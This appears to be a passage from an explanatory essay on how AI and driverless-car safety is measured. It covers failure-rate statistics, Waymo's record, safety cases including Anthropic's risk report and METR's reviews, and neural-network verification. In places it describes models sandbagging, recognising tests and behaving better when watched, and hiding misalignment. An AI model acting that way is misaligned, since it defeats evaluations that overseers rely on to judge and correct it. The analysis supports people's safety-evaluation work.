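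In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did the same calculation for driverless cars. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles Americans drove. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

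Software companies can run tests much faster, but they also have far more users. Suppose a developer tries 100,000 prompts on a model and finds no dangerous output. The upper bound on the rate of dangerous outputs is then three in 100,000. If the model answers a billion prompts a day, that result is consistent with up to 30,000 dangerous outputs a day. Lowering the bound to one a day would take three billion test prompts with no dangerous output, and somebody would have to judge every answer.

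A guard that screens the model's outputs can reduce the amount of testing needed. With 100,000 failure-free trials of each, testers could show that the model produces a dangerous output at most three times in 100,000, and that the guard misses at most three in every 100,000 dangerous outputs. If the two fail independently, which neither test checks, at most about one output in a billion is dangerous and gets through. At a billion outputs a day, that is about one a day, compared with 30,000 without the guard.

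The rule of three also makes assumptions about the trials themselves:

- They are a random sample of real use. If doctors write the hospital's questions, with full histories and correct medical terms, a good score may say little about frightened patients typing at two in the morning.
- They are independent. Asking one question 300 times is not the same as asking 300 questions.
- The system stays the same between the test and its use.
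- Testers recognise a failure when they see one. This is easy with a car crash and harder with slightly wrong advice about a stomach ache.

### The record of driverless cars

A short test is enough to show that a car is very unsafe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about three times in every 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. A car that crashes this often has only about a one-in-20 chance of driving 1,000 miles without a crash.

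Showing that a driverless car is safer than a human driver takes far longer. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has come closest to doing so. Driverless cars are the best-documented case of a learned system tested in use, and Waymo's *Safety Impact* figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
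|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its crashes regardless of who caused them, using the reports that operators must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It compares them with human drivers' crashes from police records for the same areas. Waymo excludes freeways from both sets of data and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32% of them to the police.

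The precision of these percentages depends on the number of crashes. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If the human rate is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three crashes, where 58 would be expected, so its interval is wider, at roughly 85% to 99%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles. It found the largest improvement at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes and an interval of 87% to 99%.

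The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles, it found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. Police-reportable crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS did the analysis independently, but it needed Waymo's mileage data.

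One possible flaw is that many of the taxis are empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the crashes of all driverless operators with those of human drivers. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. But about half of the driverless cars had no passenger. When Jang counted only the occupied cars, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags go off even in an empty car. Since Waymo's crashes with an airbag deployment are down by as much as its crashes with an injury, empty cars are probably not the main reason for its results.

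Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind about eight times as often as driverless cars hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two are equally common. This fits the idea that driverless cars cause fewer crashes, although a car that brakes abruptly might also get hit more often.

Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, therefore compared Waymo's insurance claims over about 25 million miles with those for human drivers of recent car models. Waymo still had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

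The evidence about deaths is much less certain. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. Its total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo was testing its own software in its own simulator.

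Some critics think it is still unclear whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, adds that there are many better ways to make roads safer. A report by researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall than New York's ride-hail drivers, but 1.5 times their rate of crashes causing death or serious injury. The newsletter Changing Lanes replied that a single incident makes up a third of the statistical case. If that means three crashes in all, the 95% interval around the 1.5 runs from about 0.3 to 4.4, so the comparison is very weak evidence about which group has the higher rate of these crashes.

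There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than the average driver does. Comparable evidence does not yet exist for deaths, or for driving on freeways or in snow.

### What a good average can hide

Waymo's taxis in Atlanta and Austin have driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The company updated its software in November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

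Freeway closures caused similar trouble. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 taxis after some drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. On 5 November three taxis entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to get past highway-patrol vehicles holding back traffic. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo suspended freeway trips in all its other markets too.

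Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls over how its vehicles handled closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. The company was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem.

Crash rates measure harm, so they leave out hazards that cause none, such as a taxi driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus or closed-lane cases, so those cases don't affect its crash rates, which also exclude freeways.

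Total mileage is also weak evidence that a particular fix works. To show that the updated software passes fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with stopped buses and no violation. Miles driven without such an encounter would not help. Waymo also pools results from many software versions, because a single version rarely drives far enough to judge. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole service, but it does not show that the newest version is as good as the average.

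Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, had a much worse failure. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too. It then pulled over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. Pulling over after a crash is usually the right thing to do, but the requirement itself was wrong, as it was with Boeing's MCAS. The taxi would have passed a test of whether it pulled over.

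California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and said the company had not shown officials the video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted that it had sent a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. The case matters for the statistics as well, since federal crash data consist of operators' own reports. (Who should check such reports is a question for auditors.)

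### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

Miles driven are a convenient measure of how much a self-driving taxi has been used, and human drivers provide a benchmark for its safety. General-purpose models have no measure or benchmark as good. A developer can sample last month's conversations, but next month a hospital or a law firm may start using the model for something new. Failures are also harder to count than car crashes, which police attend. If a patient's appendix bursts after a chatbot gave them bad advice, nobody may ever connect the two.

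Testing one phrasing of a harmful request doesn't show how a model will respond to other phrasings. Levy and Perl cite earlier research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases after minor changes in wording.

Models also change quickly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, 16 of which had come out since the researchers finished collecting their questions in late July. The researchers had to leave out another model because Google had retired it and was sending requests for it to a newer one. If a hospital's model were replaced this way, its test results could describe a model it no longer used.

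The rule of three assumes that failures occur at random, but an attacker searches for a prompt that works, uses it repeatedly and shares it with others. Random testing with ordinary questions would almost never have caught the system that answered bomb-making questions in Morse code. Once somebody found that flaw, the failure rate on ordinary questions gave little assurance that the system was safe.

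Finally, frontier models in recent evaluations have often written in their reasoning that a scenario looked artificial or might be a test, and some have behaved better when they did. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the conditions of an emissions test and cut pollution only then. A model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it.

More tests of the same kind don't solve this, because even a million clean trials would only sample how the model behaves in tests. Developers can make their tests more realistic, or they can monitor the model after release, which is how the evidence about driverless cars was gathered. But monitoring real use means reading users' conversations, and it finds failures only after people have encountered them.

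### Right once and right every time

Even without attackers or suspicion, models can be inconsistent. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, wrote 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used the results to estimate how often a model would answer every question in a group correctly four times in a row.

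The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When all 16 answers had to be right, these models averaged 86%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 69% on a single try to 19%.

Some of this drop is just arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors cluster. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the rest came from questions it got right only some of the time.

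Testers therefore learn less from repeating a question than from asking a new one. They also can't infer much from a correct answer to a similar question. When one of the better models failed in a group of four similar questions, it usually failed on just one and got the other three right every time. An assistant that handles one description of chest pain well might still mishandle another. However, most of the errors in this study came from misreading images, so the hospital would have to check this for itself.

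Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't represent real use well, so users should not expect an 86% failure rate. The study also cannot show whether people are more consistent than the models. Individual volunteers got 91% of the original questions right, but nobody asked them to answer each one four times along with its variants.

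### Certificates with a number on them

Levy and Perl want regulators to certify AI systems based on test results. They criticise the EU AI Act and similar frameworks for requiring developers to control risk without specifying how much risk is acceptable. Under their proposal, a public authority would first set a maximum failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer would then sample the system's behaviour in those conditions and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The system would pass if the bound was within the limit.

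Their example is an emergency-braking system whose neural network has to recognise pedestrians. For the second stage they would use RoMA, a tool that Levy helped to develop. It works as follows:

1. Take a photograph in which the network correctly recognises a pedestrian.
2. Make many slightly altered copies, with some glare, for instance, or scratches on the lens.
3. For each copy, record how much confidence the network gives to its favourite wrong answer.
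4. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, rescaling them if necessary.
5. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to cause a mistake.

A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this with many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

Testers can get around the rule of three by fitting a bell curve to their results. This lets them estimate the rate of a failure they have never seen, much as engineers estimate the chance of a record flood using data from ordinary years. But the estimate depends on the far end of the curve, where testers have few or no observations to check it against.

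The evidence for RoMA comes from much more common failures. In one test with random typing errors, it estimated that a language model would give a stable answer 94.44% of the time, and the exact figure was 94.61%. That 0.17-point error hardly matters when the model fails about 5% of the time. But for the braking system, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, and 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times one in a billion.

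The margin of error is an even bigger obstacle. gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula in which halving the margin takes four times as many samples. For a margin of t at 99% confidence, the number of photographs needed is

n = ln(100) / (2t²)

A margin of one percentage point requires about 23,000 photographs, and a margin of one in a billion requires more than two billion billion, even if the network never makes a mistake. Simply counting failures would require fewer than five billion trials, with no failures, for the same confidence. Levy and Perl say developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but don't calculate it for their own example. They also report no measurements from a real braking system, and describe the case as a proof of concept.

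They acknowledge several other limits. The certificate does not cover attackers or conditions outside the agreed range. Random sampling can miss a narrow weakness that has catastrophic results. With typing errors, language models' scores often do not follow a bell curve, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. The method is therefore far from being able to certify the hospital's assistant.

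The first stage is the better half of the proposal because a regulator that had to publish a limit would have to decide openly how many dangerous answers are tolerable. Anyone could then retest the system against that limit, including after an update. For modest limits, counting failures in tests is often enough. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, provided the trials resemble real use. To show that failures are much rarer than that, developers also need other kinds of evidence and a safety case that combines all of it.

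The authority would also have to choose the right conditions to certify. If it had certified Waymo's taxis for ordinary traffic but overlooked school buses, the certificate could have been accurate and the taxis would still have driven past stopped school buses.

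## Can a written safety case justify releasing a powerful model?

In a safety case, a system's makers explain why they think it is safe and how their tests, analyses and design choices support that belief, so that critics can look for weak steps in the argument. Frontier developers took up the idea in 2024, and by late 2026 outsiders had reviewed several attempts at something like a safety case.

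### From reactors to oil platforms

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to 1965, when Britain formally introduced them for nuclear power. Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that its plant meets it. The alternative is for the regulator to write detailed rules, such as how thick a pipe must be, and check that the operator follows them. Safety cases suit technologies that change faster than rule books, or that only the operator understands well, but they require a regulator who can recognise a bad argument.

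Other industries often adopted the method after a disaster. In 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. In 1992, after a public inquiry, Britain required every offshore operator to produce a safety case. Makers of military aircraft, driverless cars and medical systems now write safety cases too. The documents can be very long, so engineers often draw the argument as a diagram that runs from one main claim at the top to the test reports at the bottom.

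### A small case for the hospital

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose the hospital wants to let its assistant draft prescription requests for adult outpatients. The hospital's main claim is that at most one request in 100,000 will give a patient a medicine that is dangerous with something else they take. A guard checks each request against the patient's list of medicines, and a doctor then approves or rejects it. The hospital supports its main claim with three smaller ones, using the rule of three to calculate upper bounds on failure rates from tests that found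 no failures.

| Claim | Evidence | Worst rate the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rarely drafts a dangerous request | 300 test requests, none dangerous | 1 request in 100 is dangerous |
| The guard blocks nearly all dangerous requests | 300 dangerous requests planted by testers, all blocked | 1 dangerous request in 100 gets past |
| Doctors reject most dangerous requests that reach them | 30 planted requests, all rejected | 1 dangerous request in 10 gets past |

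The argument is that a patient comes to harm only if the assistant, the guard and the doctor all fail. Multiplying the three rates gives one in 100,000, which is exactly the limit. (Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so the hospital can be at least 85% confident that all three hold at once.)

Multiplying is only valid if the three fail independently, so the case needs a fourth claim that they do. The hospital has no test for this claim. It can only offer the plausible argument that the guard and the doctor should make different mistakes because the guard is ordinary code and the doctor is a person.

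A pharmacist reads the case and disagrees, remembering the scanned letters from the STPA analysis. Neither the assistant nor the guard can read the letters, and busy doctors rely on the same electronic list as the guard, so all three will miss a medicine that appears only in a scan. The tests could not have revealed this, because every planted request involved a medicine on the list.

Safety engineers call a rebuttal like this a defeater. This one refutes the claim of independence without undermining the three test results. The hospital checks its records and finds that one request in 50 is for a patient with a medicine that appears only in a scan. One in 20 of those requests conflicts with that medicine. So about one request in 1,000 is dangerous and gets through, which is 100 times the limit.

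The hospital has to change the system to repair the case, because better wording or more tests of the same kind won't be enough. It blocks the assistant from requesting any drug while the patient's record contains an unread scan, until a pharmacist has copied the medicines onto the list. If pharmacists overlook one medicine in 200, the danger from scans falls to one request in 200,000.

That is still too much, because the original argument had already used up the whole allowance. The hospital tests the guard on another 300 planted requests. If the guard blocks all of them too, its worst miss rate halves, the original part of the risk falls to one in 200,000, and the two parts total one in 100,000. When somebody then asks about the aspirin that patients buy at the supermarket, which is on no list, the hospital has to work through the argument again.

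The safety case made the prescription system safer because one of its assumptions was written plainly enough for a pharmacist to challenge it. The same test reports without an argument would probably not have had that effect.

Lee and colleagues point out that conventional safety cases assume the approved system will not change. But an update to the hospital's model would leave the first row of the table without support. The researchers want software that ties each claim to live measurements, so that such a change shows up in the case.

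### What developers can argue about a frontier model

Two papers proposed using safety cases for frontier models in 2024, one by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors in the spring and one by Marie Buhl and colleagues in the autumn. Both cited the method's use in other hazardous industries as a reason to try it. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic the same year and began writing templates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

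Most of these cases rely on a few kinds of argument. The simplest, called inability, is that the model can't do the harm in question. To argue that a model can't help people carry out serious cyberattacks, a developer lists the ways it might help, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model fails them even when skilled testers try to get the best out of it. The advantage of this argument is that it doesn't depend on what users want or how the model is disposed to behave. But the testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The argument also no longer holds once the model becomes capable enough to pass the tests.

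The developer then has to argue that safeguards prevent the harm. For example, the model could explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but it refuses, filters catch the requests it fails to refuse, and the company bans people who keep trying. The evidence has to come from determined attempts to get past these safeguards.

A developer may also argue that a model wouldn't do harm even if it could, because training has given it good dispositions. The evidence for this comes mainly from tests that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, and it is weaker if the model can tell it is being tested. Clymer and colleagues added a more speculative argument, in which people defer to an AI adviser that has already earned their confidence.

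Lee and colleagues also describe comparing the new system with whatever it replaces. The hospital might argue that its assistant gives no worse advice than the telephone line it used before. This is practical when nobody can say what the right answer would have been, but nobody may ever have shown that the telephone line was safe. Frontier models raise a further problem if the baseline is the previous model, because each could be slightly riskier than the last and still pass.

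### The complaint from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of a research centre for safe AI at the University of York, think frontier developers have adopted the term "safety case" but not most of the method. Two of the three are engineers in the tradition the developers borrowed from.

According to Feakins and colleagues, a conventional safety case begins when the design does and continues until the system is scrapped. Engineers record a hazard, change the design to remove it or make it rarer, document the remaining risk, and name a person who accepts that risk. A frontier safety case usually starts when the model is finished. The developer tests the model, finds nothing bad enough to stop the release, and writes that up as the safety case. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development,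 rather than because test flights ended without a crash. Engine makers do run tests, such as checking what a bird strike does to a propeller, but as one step of many.

They also argue that the record of safety cases in other industries, which Clymer and Buhl used to justify the method, supports frontier safety cases only if these share the features that made the method work. If those features are missing, they say, developers should call the document something else, such as evidence presented at release.

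Some of their other criticisms concern details. One published template bases its claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly on test results, with no argument in between. This is a defect, because the argument should explain why a model's failure on those tests rules out that risk. They also object that Clymer and colleagues count only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Under that definition, it is unclear when a slightly wrong goal acquired in training becomes a hazard, or who decides, whereas an engineer would log it as soon as somebody noticed it.

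Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative safety case that covers two dangers: that a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that it only pretends to share its developer's aims. For each danger, they argue separately about development, release and the period after release. The weapons argument starts with the training data, which is too large for a developer to remove every dangerous fact. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds further protections for those it still answers. Training a model to refuse can also make it flatter its users, and a named person at the company has to accept that risk.

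The sketch is useful as an outline, but its evidence comes from published research on various models, so it doesn't show that anyone could complete such a case for a real model. It also covers the hardest problem only briefly. British safety law requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they can stop when a further precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues admit that the severity of human extinction looks infinite in such a calculation, and suggest that the principle eases the difficulty. It's hard to see how, because if the harm is infinite, no precaution costs too much and a developer could never stop adding more.

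Their main complaint still seems right. If a company starts its safety case only after spending a fortune to train a model, its only options are to release the model, restrict it, add filters or throw it away. The hospital's pharmacist, by contrast, spoke up while the prescription system was still easy to change.

### The Nimrod

Conventional industries have also written bad safety cases. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the senior barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that escaping fuel had probably caught fire on a very hot air duct. Modifications over several decades had created the danger, and nobody responsible had recognised how serious it was.

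The Nimrod had a safety case, which was meant to find dangers like this one. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work between 2001 and 2004. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". When the company presented its work as complete, about 40% of the hazards it had listed were still open, meaning nobody had yet shown them to be under control. QinetiQ, the Ministry of Defence's independent adviser, signed off the work without reading the reports.

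Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that the people writing the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the document as a formality and wrote its argument to fit what they already believed, producing what engineers call paper safety.

The disaster supports Feakins and colleagues in one way, because this safety case also described something already built. But it also counts against them, because the Ministry of Defence had long experience of safety cases, official standards for writing them, and a rule that they should be independently checked, and still nobody found the duct. An AI company that adopted every technique in the York paper could fail in the same way if its staff were already sure that the model was safe.

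### Arguing for a conclusion you already hold

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, thinks the format encourages this. In a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in regulation, she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and treat ambiguous evidence as support, a tendency known as confirmation bias. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is *unsafe*, as they do in a hazard analysis, because they will then collect different evidence and interpret it differently.

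Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has raised a similar objection about frontier models. According to Feakins and colleagues, he says safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that writing one distorts what a company believes, and he thinks developers would do better to focus on gathering evidence. He also doubts that companies will manage to produce convincing cases if very powerful AI arrives soon.

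Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has rediscovered an old debate about paper safety. They say a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk from the start of development onwards. On this view, his objection applies only to the kind of safety case AI researchers have been writing.

This answers him in principle, but the Nimrod's safety case was supposed to be the proper kind, so it matters a great deal who writes a case and who gains if it succeeds. Clymer and colleagues sensibly suggested that reviewers read a safety case next to a "risk case", in which someone else argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues dismiss this, partly because British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. But those were a different idea with the same name, which Haddon-Cave had proposed as a replacement for safety cases, to remind the people writing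 them what to look for. A second document by a hostile author is a much more direct remedy for the bias that Leveson describes, and the hospital's pharmacist provided that remedy without the hospital having to arrange it.

### Anthropic's risk report

The closest thing to a full safety case for frontier models is a series of reports by Anthropic on what its own models might do. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for later obligations. They concluded that the risk of a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions was "very low, but not fully negligible".

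Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July, including unreleased ones. According to a security writer's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it runs to 186 pages and raises the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The argument for that rating has eight claims, which in plainer words are these:

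1. The models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm without anyone noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about can be expected to do little harm.
3. It is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and that Anthropic has missed.
4. If Anthropic has missed severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations, the expected harm from it is low.
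5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has thought about the right threats.
8. There is little risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned.

The report already has one of the main strengths of a safety case, because a reader who thinks the conclusion is wrong can ask which of the eight is false. The York criticism applies to it only partly, since it covers how Anthropic trained the models and how its own staff use them, as well as what happens after release.

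Claim 3 shows how much can depend on the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Anthropic supports the claim with its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the particular training these models received, and its tests of their alignment. It says two of these make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely", and it concludes from all four that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely".

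Weaker reasons can combine into a stronger one if they are independent, as the hospital's guard and doctor are, but these four seem to overlap. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed misalignment in them, and that depends on tests much like the ones Anthropic ran on the new models. If a model can recognise a test and behave well for its duration, more than one of the four reasons fails. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, saying that models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes.

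METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They relied mainly on an inability argument, based on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

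That last point is damaging because, if Anthropic would have written much the same report about a more dangerous model, reading the report should not change anyone's mind very much. The hospital's tests already had this flaw before the pharmacist spoke up, since they would have shown no problem whether or not scanned letters were dangerous.

Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal report, which included examples left out of the public version. Those examples made them less confident in Anthropic's monitoring, because they suggested it was weaker than the published evidence implied. But the reviewers had only the report to work from. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they lacked the wider access that Anthropic has since promised to outside evaluators. They could judge whether Anthropic's account of its monitoring supported its conclusions, but they couldn't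 check the monitoring itself. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or cut parts of it. It made no cuts, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

Separate evidence suggests that safeguards can lapse unnoticed. According to the security writer's summary, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests, and lowered its assessment of its past protection against known chemical and biological weapons. A safety case written during those months could have cited the classifier in good faith, despite the gap.

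METR had earlier reached a similar verdict about a different danger. Anthropic's February report argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

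So some of the better evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe to release came from releasing it. That is tolerable when the model turns out to be harmless, but as a general policy it risks discovering that a model is dangerous only after its release.

The reviewers' findings became more specific with better access. When METR reviewed the same subject in the August report, Anthropic gave it a private version and a large amount of other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, the point at which the company is supposed to become more careful.

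Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to call for outsiders to verify safety cases, because companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A developer can report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the model better behaved or only better at the tests.

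Anthropic's eight claims are structured, so her complaint only partly applies to them. But they are still hard to refute, because nobody can disprove "somewhat likely" until people agree on what would count as evidence against it. By contrast, a pharmacist with access to the records could disprove the hospital's promise of no more than one dangerous prescription in 100,000.

A written case can probably justify releasing a frontier model as long as there is good evidence that the model is too weak to cause the catastrophe in question. METR agreed about misalignment largely for this reason, and its agreement applied to models that were three months old when the review appeared. For a much more capable model, the developer would have to rely instead on safeguards and alignment, the parts of the argument METR found least convincing.

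## Can an AI system be proved safe?

Tests cover only the situations that somebody tried, so a safety case built on them leaves some doubt about the rest. A mathematical proof can cover every situation. Proving that a program has a stated property is called formal verification. Computer scientists have done it for some small, critical programs, and some researchers hope to do it for AI.

### A proof about a dose calculator

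Suppose the hospital has a short program that works out a dose of paracetamol. If the patient weighs more than 66 kg, the dose is 1,000 mg. Otherwise the program multiplies the weight by 15. A pharmacist wants to be certain that no dose exceeds 1,000 mg.

Testers could try 300 weights, but a proof needs only two cases. Above 66 kg, the dose is exactly 1,000 mg. At 66 kg or below, it is at most 66 × 15 = 990 mg. Every weight falls into one of these cases, so no weight can produce a dose above the limit.

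Suppose a nurse enters a 20 kg child's weight in pounds, as 44. The program then gives 660 mg instead of 300 mg. The proof is still correct, because 660 is less than 1,000. But the pharmacist chose a property too weak to protect children, and everyone assumed weights would be in kilograms.

### From a few lines of code to a neural network

A neural network is made of simple units called nodes. In a common design, each node multiplies its inputs by numbers set in training and adds up the results. The next step, called a ReLU, works like an if-then rule. If the total is negative, the node outputs zero; otherwise, it outputs the total.

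Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a network with only two such nodes as an example. It takes a number x, gives x to one node and −x to the other, and subtracts the second result from the first:

output = max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

The output always equals the input. If x is zero or more, the output is x − 0 = x. If x is negative, it is 0 − (−x) = x. This proves the property for every number.

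Each extra node can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 nodes could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

The Reluplex tool avoids checking most of the cases by searching for an input that would break the property. Apart from the ReLUs, a network is a set of linear equations, which a standard method can solve quickly. Reluplex lets some nodes break the ReLU rule at first, then corrects them one at a time. It splits a node into its two cases only when these corrections aren't enough. If the search ends without finding an input that breaks the property, none exists, so the property is proved.

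Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU nodes, whereas earlier tools had handled only 10 to 20 such nodes. Each network took the speed and course of its own aircraft and of an intruder as input, and output either "clear" or a recommended turn. The researchers proved, for example, that the networks never output "clear" when an intruder is close enough and on a collision course.

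Today's tools can work on much larger networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a contest with eleven teams in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The test problems still included ACAS Xu, whose networks each have about 13,000 adjustable numbers, but they also included VGG-16, a network that classifies pictures and has about 138 million.

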